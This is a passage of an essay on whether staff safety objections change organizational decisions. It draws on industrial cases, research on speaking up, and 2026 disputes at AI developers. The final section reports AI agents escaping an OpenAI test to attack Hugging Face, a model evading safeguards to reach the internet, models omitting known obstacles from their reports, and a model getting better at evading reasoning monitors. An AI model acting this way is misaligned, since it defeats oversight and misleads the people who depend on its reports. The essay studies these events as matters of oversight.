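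The Board also recommended that the government protect offshore workers from retaliation, including when they stopped work. It withdrew the recommendation in November 2017 by three votes to one, according to Barab (2017), in *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations*. ISHN's *Deepwater Horizon* reports that the dispute was partly about whether fear of retaliation had contributed to the blowout. The misread test suggests that it was not the main cause. That is a weak reason to leave workers unprotected, since in another case they may recognize the danger but fear retaliation for stopping work.

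No study seems to have measured how often workers across an industry use stop-work authority, or how often they are right to use it. Companies may keep their own logs, but these would leave out workers who considered stopping a job and decided against it.

### OceanGate

Laws against retaliation are meant to make objecting less risky for employees, but they do not give employees any say over the work. They did not stop OceanGate from firing David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, after he wrote a report in January 2018 criticizing the carbon-fibre hull of the submersible *Titan* and the lack of testing. The company was building *Titan* to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*.

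The next month he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many retaliation claims. In response, OceanGate sued him, alleging that he had breached a confidentiality agreement, CBS News reported. The two sides settled later that year, and Lochridge dropped his complaint. *Titan* imploded on a dive in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. Lochridge told the investigators that an accident had been "inevitable", according to Michigan Public (2025).

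A two-year U.S. Coast Guard inquiry into the Titan submersible found that OceanGate had used firings, and the threat of them, to discourage staff from raising safety concerns, and that OSHA had not properly followed up Lochridge's complaint (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). The investigators also thought that better coordination between OSHA and the Coast Guard might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its *Titanic* dives, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*.

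A ruling in Lochridge's favor might not have prevented the implosion of *Titan*. He had complained about the first hull, which OceanGate scrapped after finding a crack, and it was the replacement that imploded. But he had asked for proper testing, which the second hull needed just as much. A bigger obstacle was that OSHA's task was to decide whether OceanGate had punished him illegally. He could have won his case and received money without anyone inspecting the submersible. Only an agency with authority over the vessel could have kept it out of the water, and OceanGate was operating without the Coast Guard's approval.

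### Hanford

At the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, an objector lost his position, but an outside body took up his concerns. The Department of Energy was building a plant there to turn radioactive waste from old tanks into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager at the subcontractor URS, raised technical problems that he thought could affect safety. On 16 July 2010 he wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, that he had lost his place on the project for raising them.

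He had questioned whether the main contractor, Bechtel, had met a target that would earn it a bonus of several million dollars. His lawyer said URS then moved him to a basement cubicle with no meaningful work, according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011).

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board investigated and found a "chilled atmosphere adverse to safety". It warned that the project's flawed safety culture could well jeopardize the plant's mission (*Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, 2011). The Board cannot order the Energy Department to act, but the department must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. The department accepted this recommendation on 30 June 2011 and sent its plan for carrying it out in December (Department of Energy, 2011).

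In 2012 the department stopped construction of the building that would prepare the waste because of unresolved technical problems, including how to keep the waste mixed, one of the issues Tamosaitis had raised. The Board and other specialists also had doubts about mixing, so his letter can't be credited with stopping the work. But it prompted an official investigation of the site's safety culture, and officials no longer treated the matter as one man's dispute with his employer. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation* (2019) reported that the Board closed its recommendation only in July 2019, when it judged that the department had dealt with the underlying causes.

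URS dismissed Tamosaitis in 2013, and he settled his lawsuit two years later for $4.1 million. He and Lochridge both suffered for objecting, and the law did not protect either of them in time. Hanford was different because the Energy Department had to respond to a body that had technical staff and was responsible for the hazard itself.

### Being heard, being answered and being able to stop

A right to be heard obliges someone to listen to an objection. Thiokol's engineers had this right on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, as did the Boeing supervisor who got a meeting with the head of the 737 program. On its own, the right does little to constrain managers, because they can listen and then proceed as planned.

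A right to be answered requires decision-makers to give reasons, and weak reasons are harder to give when a panel has already examined the argument. The decision is still theirs, however. Specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration had such a right when they objected to the 737 MAX's rudder cables, and they were still overruled.

When people have a right to stop work, their objections halt it by default instead of letting it continue. This also makes false alarms more disruptive, which explains why organizations give the right to everyone only for small tasks. Halting a crane for ten minutes causes little disruption, but an agency might never issue a reactor licence if any employee could block one indefinitely. NASA gives a few senior people a separate sign-off on its largest decisions and lets the administrator overrule them.

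A right to an answer works as a temporary right to stop if managers must answer the objection before they proceed. Frances Kelsey's letters to Merrell had this effect. The NRC's non-concurrence process comes close to it, because staff object while the document is still a draft. A differing professional opinion (DPO) does not have this effect, as the Palo Verde case shows.

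## Statistical studies and experiments on speaking up

Organizations seldom count how often formal dissent changes a decision, so researchers have instead compared many crews, hospitals or companies and run experiments. Most of their subjects were pilots, surgical staff, office workers or laboratory volunteers, and few were engineers.

Researchers have also studied speaking up much more than how listeners respond. Pandolfo and colleagues found only 57 studies when they reviewed the research on responses to safety concerns. Six reviews and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, had already examined speaking up.

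### What crews said before 172 accidents

Reports on air accidents sometimes include a transcript of the crew's last conversation. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyses 172 such transcripts, from accidents between 1962 and 2018 that killed 11,001 people. Research assistants read 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers, marked those that raised a hazard, and scored the response in the next three remarks. Disagreement or another negative answer scored −1, no response 0, a verbal acknowledgement 1 and immediate action 2.

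Someone in the crew raised a hazard before 170 of the 172 accidents. One of the two exceptions was an Air India flight destroyed by a bomb. So it is hard to blame these accidents on crew silence alone.

However, the measure was broad enough to include captains, who had no superior in the cockpit to fear, and remarks that came too late. For example, one first officer said "We can't make anything" as the engines were failing. Older cockpit recorders also kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, when the danger was often already obvious. The transcripts therefore provide little evidence about junior staff who notice a problem days or months ahead, as engineers usually do.

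Listeners mostly responded well in Noort and colleagues' data, although the researchers emphasize how often crews ignored or rejected concerns. The average response score was 0.89, close to a verbal acknowledgement. In 82 of the accidents every response was favourable, while in 33 the crew responded poorly more than once.

Three of the flights show that a warning can fail whether or not anyone listens to it. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot said there were a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but they had no time to avoid them. A Scandinavian Airlines crew recognized that ice had damaged the engines but could do nothing about it. Better listening would clearly have helped only on the third flight, operated by TWA in 1974. The first officer said, "I hate the altitude jumping around", but the captain did not respond to this complaint about the altimeter, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

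The researchers also found no measurable link between how much the crew spoke up and the damage to the aircraft. Poor listening was associated with worse damage, but it explained only about 5% of the variation. There was little variation to explain, because 97% of the accidents wrecked or badly damaged the aircraft. Crews whose concerns met a poor response also raised fewer of them, but this link was just as weak and does not prove that the poor response made crews speak up less.

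Since the early 1980s, airlines have trained crews in crew resource management, which teaches captains to invite questions and junior members to raise them. In the transcripts, listening improved after 1981 but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, the share of remarks that raised a hazard fell. The researchers suggest that a captain who responds to a warning the first time does not need to be told again. The training may also have prevented accidents on the flights where it worked best, and those flights would be missing from the data.

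These changes appeared mainly at airlines from countries where people are less inclined to accept unequal authority. Junior crew were about one and a half times less likely to speak up when the airline's country scored 50 points higher on a scale of acceptance of unequal authority. The scores were for countries rather than individual pilots, some of whom came from a different country than their airline.

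### A second voice

Noort and colleagues could not tell whether speaking up makes an accident less likely, because they had no recordings of ordinary flights or near misses, which airlines guard closely. Accident inquiries have the same selection problem. The 45 transcripts that Pandolfo and colleagues studied in 2025 do include near misses. Their analysis was qualitative, and they did not test statistically what separated the crashes from the near misses, but they found that in several near misses it helped that someone else repeated the first warning after it failed.

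On a foggy night in 1999, a United Airlines crew took a wrong turn after landing and stopped at the edge of an active runway. The crew told the controller several times where they seemed to be. She did not believe they were near the runway, told them to stand by, and cleared a FedEx aircraft, which passed close above them as it took off. She then cleared a US Airways flight, but its crew refused to go, saying they would "stay clear of all runways" until someone had worked out what was happening. While they waited, the controller questioned the United crew and found out where they were.

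The US Airways crew had a different employer from the controller and could decline a takeoff clearance, so she could no longer carry on by default. Many objectors have neither advantage, including the Marshall engineer who agreed with Thiokol on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

Researchers would need to record a lot of ordinary work to find out how common such rescues are. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* describes a method for coding how people respond to a concern, either live or from a transcript. This method could make such a study practical where employers allow it.

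### Surgical deaths after team training

Hospitals can measure a serious outcome more easily than airlines can, because some patients die after surgery every month. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) covers 182,409 operations over three years at 108 US veterans' hospitals. The subjects were surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians.

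The training borrowed from crew resource management. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that everyone could attend. Staff learned to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a discussion after it. Trainers followed up by telephone for a year.

| | 74 trained hospitals | 34 hospitals not yet trained |
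|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |
| Fall in death rate | 18% | 7% |

The hospitals were not assigned at random. The trained group started worse and both groups ended at the same rate, so some of its larger improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad year. Neily and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing hospitals that were similar at the start. In that comparison, the fall in deaths was about 50% greater with training, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 10% to a little over 100%. Deaths also fell by about 0.5 more per 1,000 operations for each quarter a hospital had been in the program, which is some evidence that the training mattered. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*,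 later found fewer complications too, but they used data from the same study, so this is not independent confirmation.

It is less clear that speaking up was the reason. Fewer than half of the trained hospitals reported better communication among their operating staff. In several of their success stories, a team discovered during a briefing that, for example, a patient was taking a drug that prevents clotting or that the team needed extra equipment. A nurse needs little courage to mention a missing implant when the team reaches that question on the checklist. The benefit may therefore have come much more from asking everyone before each operation than from making anyone bolder.

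This is encouraging for engineers, because it is easier to introduce a routine question than to change people's character. But a checklist can only cover hazards that someone has already thought of, and *Challenger*'s launch criteria did not include the temperature of the seals.

### Why more reports can mean fewer problems

Many American companies have a hotline or website where employees can report wrongdoing. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made at more than 1,000 listed companies, using records from a firm that runs these systems. Employees of all kinds made the reports, typically about theft, harassment or financial manipulation, so few can have resembled an engineer's objection to a design.

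Companies that used their internal reporting systems more had less legal trouble afterwards. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, an increase in use of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. The association was stronger over three years. The magazine Internal Auditor adds that companies with more reports also had fewer and smaller government fines.

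A company that receives more reports does not necessarily have more problems, because the number of reports also depends on how many of its problems employees are willing to mention. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), by the same researchers, compares companies to families and suggests that a teenager who brings problems to the dinner table is likely to handle them better than one who keeps quiet. As an invented example, suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 20% of them, while another has 60 and its staff report 70%. The second company receives 42 reports and the first only 20, but the second has 18 unreported problems and the first has 80.

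The figures do not show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Stubben and Welch also found that companies were less likely to use their systems actively if they were growing very fast, had weak internal controls or showed signs of manipulating their earnings. Such companies would probably be sued more often regardless of how many reports they received. Good management may explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits, and lawsuits are a poor measure of accidents.

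The number of reports also measures how often people speak up and leaves out what the company did in response. Soltes (2020) introduced *Paper Versus Practice*, a field study of hotlines, by pointing out how little was known about how they respond to real allegations. Still, the correlation is a good reason not to read a rising number of objections as a sign that a company is getting worse, or a low number as a sign that it is doing well.

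### When each person holds part of the case

Different Boeing employees knew different important facts about MCAS, and no single fact looked decisive. Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which group members have enough information to find the best choice only if they pool what they know.

In a simplified, invented example, three engineers must decide whether to restart a plant or wait. There are nine relevant facts, labelled A to I, and all count equally.

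| | Reasons to restart | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer knows | A, B, C | D, E |
| Second engineer knows | A, B, C | F, G |
| Third engineer knows | A, B, C | H, I |
| The three together know | A, B, C | D, E, F, G, H, I |

Each engineer has three reasons to restart and two to wait, so each prefers to restart. Together they have six reasons to wait. If they open the meeting by asking who favours restarting, they will find that they all agree and may end the discussion there.

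Discussion helps, but it favours facts that everyone already knows. If each of three engineers has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact known to all three has an 87.5% chance of coming up, compared with 50% for a fact known to only one. The engineers will therefore spend much of the meeting on facts they all knew beforehand, and may take the repetition as confirmation.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best candidate significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. They did best when one member had favoured the right candidate from the start. The groups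 that disagreed also had more intensive and less one-sided discussions.

So an objection can be useful even if the objector is mistaken. In the plant example, a fourth engineer who wrongly insisted that a pump was about to fail might get the others to discuss everything they knew, including the six reasons to wait. Managers tend to count objections as right or wrong, which overlooks this benefit.

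The groups in the experiment chose among invented candidates rather than making engineering decisions, and nobody's career depended on the answer. Each group's own information also pointed to a correct choice. Dissent can bring out facts that people already have, but not the results of a test nobody has run. It would probably have helped more with MCAS than in the *Columbia* case, where the engineers needed pictures that did not exist.

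### Silence in front of a visible hazard

In an experiment, researchers can ensure that a hazard is present and watch how people respond. Noort, Reader and Gillespie's *Walking the Plank* experiments showed volunteers a weak-looking wooden plank that someone was going to walk across. They belong to a series of twelve experiments with 1,222 participants in all.

Some participants spoke up and some did not. The researchers asked about concerns separately, so they could tell which silent participants had been worried. When they changed how dangerous the plank seemed, participants' readiness to speak also changed.

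People's accounts of whether they had spoken up did not match what the researchers observed. This was the most awkward result for anyone who relies on surveys, because much of the research on speaking up consists of such accounts or of answers about what people would do in an imagined situation. However, the laboratory plank experiment differs greatly from an engineering dispute, because the danger is physical and easy to understand, and the volunteers had no manager, deadline or salary to think about.

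### How luck rewards the manager who overruled

A manager who overrules a sound objection will often face no bad consequences. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested how people judge such a manager. Participants read about a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented the failure, and then rated the manager. The participants included students and, unusually for this kind of research, NASA employees and contractors.

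Participants rated the manager who had been lucky about as well as the one who had succeeded, and rated both much higher than the one who had failed. An organization that promotes people on such ratings will reward managers for overruling good objections, as long as no failure follows.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. The probability of failure felt less dangerous to them, though they did not necessarily think it had fallen. A safe outcome can justify lowering an estimate a little, as the arithmetic for the STS-121 launch shows, but the participants' choices changed more than their estimates did, which is harder to defend.

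This fits the history of the shuttle's O-rings and foam. It suggests that Thiokol's and NASA's engineers struggled to persuade their managers with data because the managers could accept the data and still feel safe.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened became more careful. An engineer who wants a near miss taken seriously should therefore describe how close it came to disaster, for example by reporting how much of a seal was left.

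BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study, co-written by the management researcher Peter Madsen, of problems recorded during NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was more likely to recognize a near miss when its leaders emphasized safety over other goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project. The study is closer to real engineering work than most of the research, but it found a correlation within one agency, and recognizing a near miss does not ensure that anyone acts on it.

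### Why inquiries find warnings and surveys find silence

The studies and the case histories both show that a warning can fail after someone has given it, but they seem to differ on how common silence is. Inquiries into *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and Texas City all found people who had raised concerns, and nearly every cockpit transcript recorded someone doing so. Yet earlier research, much of it based on surveys and imagined or simulated situations, suggests that people voice only about 44% of their safety concerns. Noort, Reader and Gillespie can appear to take both sides. *The sounds of safety silence* (2021) calls withheld concerns a critical contributor to accidents, while their cockpit study, published a month earlier, warns against assuming that accidents result from a lack of speaking up.

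Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each figure counts. The 44% is a share of concerns, and the 170 out of 172 is a share of accidents in which somebody voiced at least one. If people voice each concern with a probability of 44%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* concerns gets voiced is

1 − 0.56ⁿ.

If each concern has a 44% chance of being voiced, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is voiced is 82% for three concerns and 99% for eight. A crew in trouble can easily have eight concerns in half an hour, and a company building an aircraft has thousands of employees. An inquiry will then almost always find a warning, even though people kept most of their concerns to themselves. Real concerns are not independent, since a manager who frightens a whole department may silence everyone in it.

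The two methods also define speaking up differently. Investigators look for any warning, even an e-mail to a colleague, while a survey may ask whether employees would take a concern to management. The Boeing employees who questioned MCAS spoke up by the first standard but mostly stayed silent by the second, which is consistent with Boeing's own survey finding that staff were afraid to report pressure. At Texas City, the Telos consultants heard from employees who had pointed out hazards and still feared a catastrophe. Rodney Rocha would count as both speaking up and staying silent, because he asked for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing but then never sent his most strongly worded e-mail.

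Silence matters even when somebody has spoken up. A manager who hears one objection can attribute it to one person's caution. The colleagues who keep quiet may hold the facts that would make the objection convincing, as in a hidden profile, or their support may be enough to make the manager reconsider. Encouraging more people to speak can therefore improve how well managers listen, even after someone has warned of the hazard.

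## What staff objections have done at AI developers

Employees of AI developers have objected alone, in small groups and, once, as nearly an entire company. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Several of its disputes became public because employees talked to reporters, and similar disputes at Google, Meta or Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, may have stayed private. The number of known cases therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's staff object more than others or that its managers listen less. The evidence is mostly journalism, company statements and participants' own accounts, so it is thinner than the evidence the shuttle commissions could collect.

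### Warnings about monitoring

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to the full article, reprinted by DT Next. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

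An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI kept improving its security but recognized "a need to move faster". He also said it had slowed some AI development.

The reporters saw the e-mails, so the evidence for the warning doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The claim that nothing changed comes from two unnamed employees. The Times discloses in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. By this account, the executives cited the schedule as their reason and did not argue that the monitoring was good enough. Supervisors at Texas City gave a similar reason for postponing the repair of a gauge they knew was faulty.

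It is less clear that heeding the two employees would have prevented the attack. Monitoring stops an agent only if someone sees the alarm in time and can shut the agent down. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An alarm on the first day might have cut the attack short, but reading a log a week later would not have protected Hugging Face. Preventing the agents from getting out would have required stronger barriers as well as better monitoring.

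Later events suggest the problem was hard to fix even when managers wanted to fix it. In September OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. A review of past activity then found other unauthorized access that nobody had noticed. So the employees were right that monitoring was weak, but better monitoring would more likely have shortened the July attack than prevented it.

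OpenAI has since built something close to what they seem to have wanted. According to Inc. Russia, in November it described a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly. Outsiders cannot check how well it works.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and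 that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour.

OpenAI changed a decision after its staff raised a safety concern, so in the broad sense it heeded them. But the researchers appear to have been reporting results of tests the company had assigned to them. There is no public evidence that executives wanted to release the model anyway, or that any researcher had to defy a manager. Managers stopped because a measurement did not meet a limit, so the decision looks more like NASA's postponement of *Challenger* because of crosswinds than like Thiokol's argument over the seals.

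The decision to delay counts in their favour, because they could have lowered the limit instead. But delaying was unusually easy at the time. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for a slowdown. The two employees who wrote to executives months earlier could not point to a failed test or a recent scandal.

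OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after it announced the delay. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

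It is hard to tell whether the delay fixed the problems the researchers had found. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 over how well the model stayed within its authority and how well it told users what work it had done. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports test results for the successors, but the passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compare them with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, rather than with GPT-6.1.

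In most tests of whether the models behave as OpenAI intends, the new versions did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But when reporting their work, they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about, which is similar to the second fault in GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

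### Pressure over a political group

OpenAI's staff have also objected to its politics. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that had campaigned against state AI laws. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group, one of them told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

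On 1 June OpenAI published a statement saying that no outside political group spoke for it and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed the statement for employees that day. Some staff were pleased, and one researcher said they could now show the statement to congressional aides.

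Transformer's reporting casts doubt on how separate OpenAI and Leading the Future were. Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs its sister organization Build American AI, wrote in a text message in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded it or its affiliates and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane was no longer involved.

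These statements may not contradict each other. Leamer also wrote that Leading the Future funded his organization, so he may have been thinking of Brockman's personal donation when he named OpenAI. But employees had asked how much influence the company had, and a denial that it paid or directed the group doesn't fully answer their question.

Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer does not establish that staff pressure caused the switch. This change may have mattered more than the first, because a company's position on a bill can affect what the law requires of it, while a public statement about a political group is easy to make.

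### When nearly everyone threatened to leave

Staff exerted by far their greatest pressure in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and had a stated duty to humanity. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that board members had discovered, among other things, that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for improvements to GPT-4.

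Three days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, employees circulated a letter calling the board "not capable of overseeing OpenAI". Fortune (2023) reported that the signers threatened to join a new team Altman would lead at Microsoft. Neuron Makers' *Five days* counts more than 700 signatures from about 770 employees, or 91%, while Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* gives about 95%. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted to remove Altman. Altman was soon back in charge, but *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reported warnings that staff might still leave.

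The threat to leave was believable because almost all the staff made it and Microsoft had jobs for them. The signers also made demands that the board could meet by itself: that its members resign, that new independent directors replace them, and that Altman and Brockman return. In Hirschman's terms, the prospect of exit made their voice much stronger.

But they used it to restore a chief executive, not to make the company safer, and did so against the body that was supposed to oversee him. Many of them also had money at stake, as nearly 800 employees stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Staff who demanded a long delay to a product would be acting against their financial interests.

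Altman also pushed for the letter. Late on 19 November he texted Mira Murati, then interim chief executive, that the team needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, which reproduces messages from public records. This doesn't prove the letter was his idea, because people may already have been discussing one when he asked her, hours earlier, whether the team should send a letter to the board.

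The signatures also don't show whether employees signed out of conviction or under pressure to conform. In an online discussion, *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter recalled a document that people in communist Czechoslovakia had been afraid not to sign. The comparison is not evidence about OpenAI, but an employee may find it hard to refuse when nine in ten colleagues have signed.

### A letter asking for a slower pace

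In the summer of 2026, staff at several major AI developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. This demand was much harder to grant than those of 2023, because no single company could deliver an international slowdown.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman then endorsed the idea of "pacing" the most advanced research, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them. Exame (2026) points out that his proposal does not commit any company to stop.

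The letter probably helped, since its signers had asked for a slowdown before the executives endorsed one. But the Hugging Face attack happened between the two events and probably did more. Coxon described an independent report on the attack as a shock, and he resigned days after it appeared. OpenAI's pause also had a more immediate cause, its agents' unauthorized behaviour, and the company had resumed training and releasing models by mid-November.

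The most concrete step since then is OpenAI's move to bring in outside evaluators. In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

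In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators get only the access each assessment needs. An employee who wants OpenAI to keep the pledge can now cite both the pledge and the agreements, but still has to persuade managers that the agreements don't fulfill it.

### Three dismissals

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Wang had signed the summer letter.

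All three had objected to AI designs that might make models harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni said he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, so it reached people who could act on it.

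Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, and the company allowed METR a limited inquiry.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. According to Balesni, the security staff were looking for contacts with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom they suspected of being the leaker. Greenblatt denies being the leaker. OpenAI dismissed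 the three a week later.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three dismissed employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had acknowledged. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations.

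The researchers deny leaking anything and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. In an open letter, they wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing his proposal, as Financial Express reported. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ.

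| | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong. | It has not linked the dismissals to communication with METR. |
| **Balesni** | Talking too much to outside safety groups, and using disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason. |
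| **Wang** | Repeatedly opening an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. | The access itself was not a problem. |

OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, which rules it thinks they broke, or what its investigators found. The public also doesn't know who gave The Information its story, or whether other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs.

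Without those facts, nobody outside can tell whether this was retaliation. The timing is weak evidence because it fits both retaliation and a real violation. People who work with outside investigators have more chances to break confidentiality rules and to annoy executives. OpenAI could also have punished a real violation more harshly because of who committed it. The best test would be to compare this case with how it treated other staff who did the same things.

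The rules may have been unclear, because the researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. If so, someone in Korbak's position could have broken a rule without knowing it, or followed a norm that managers later rejected.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other staff from objecting. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found similar fears among staff, and reprisals were hard to prove there too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that another safety employee, David Robinson, resigned at around the same time and wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". No reported evidence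 connects his departure with the firings.

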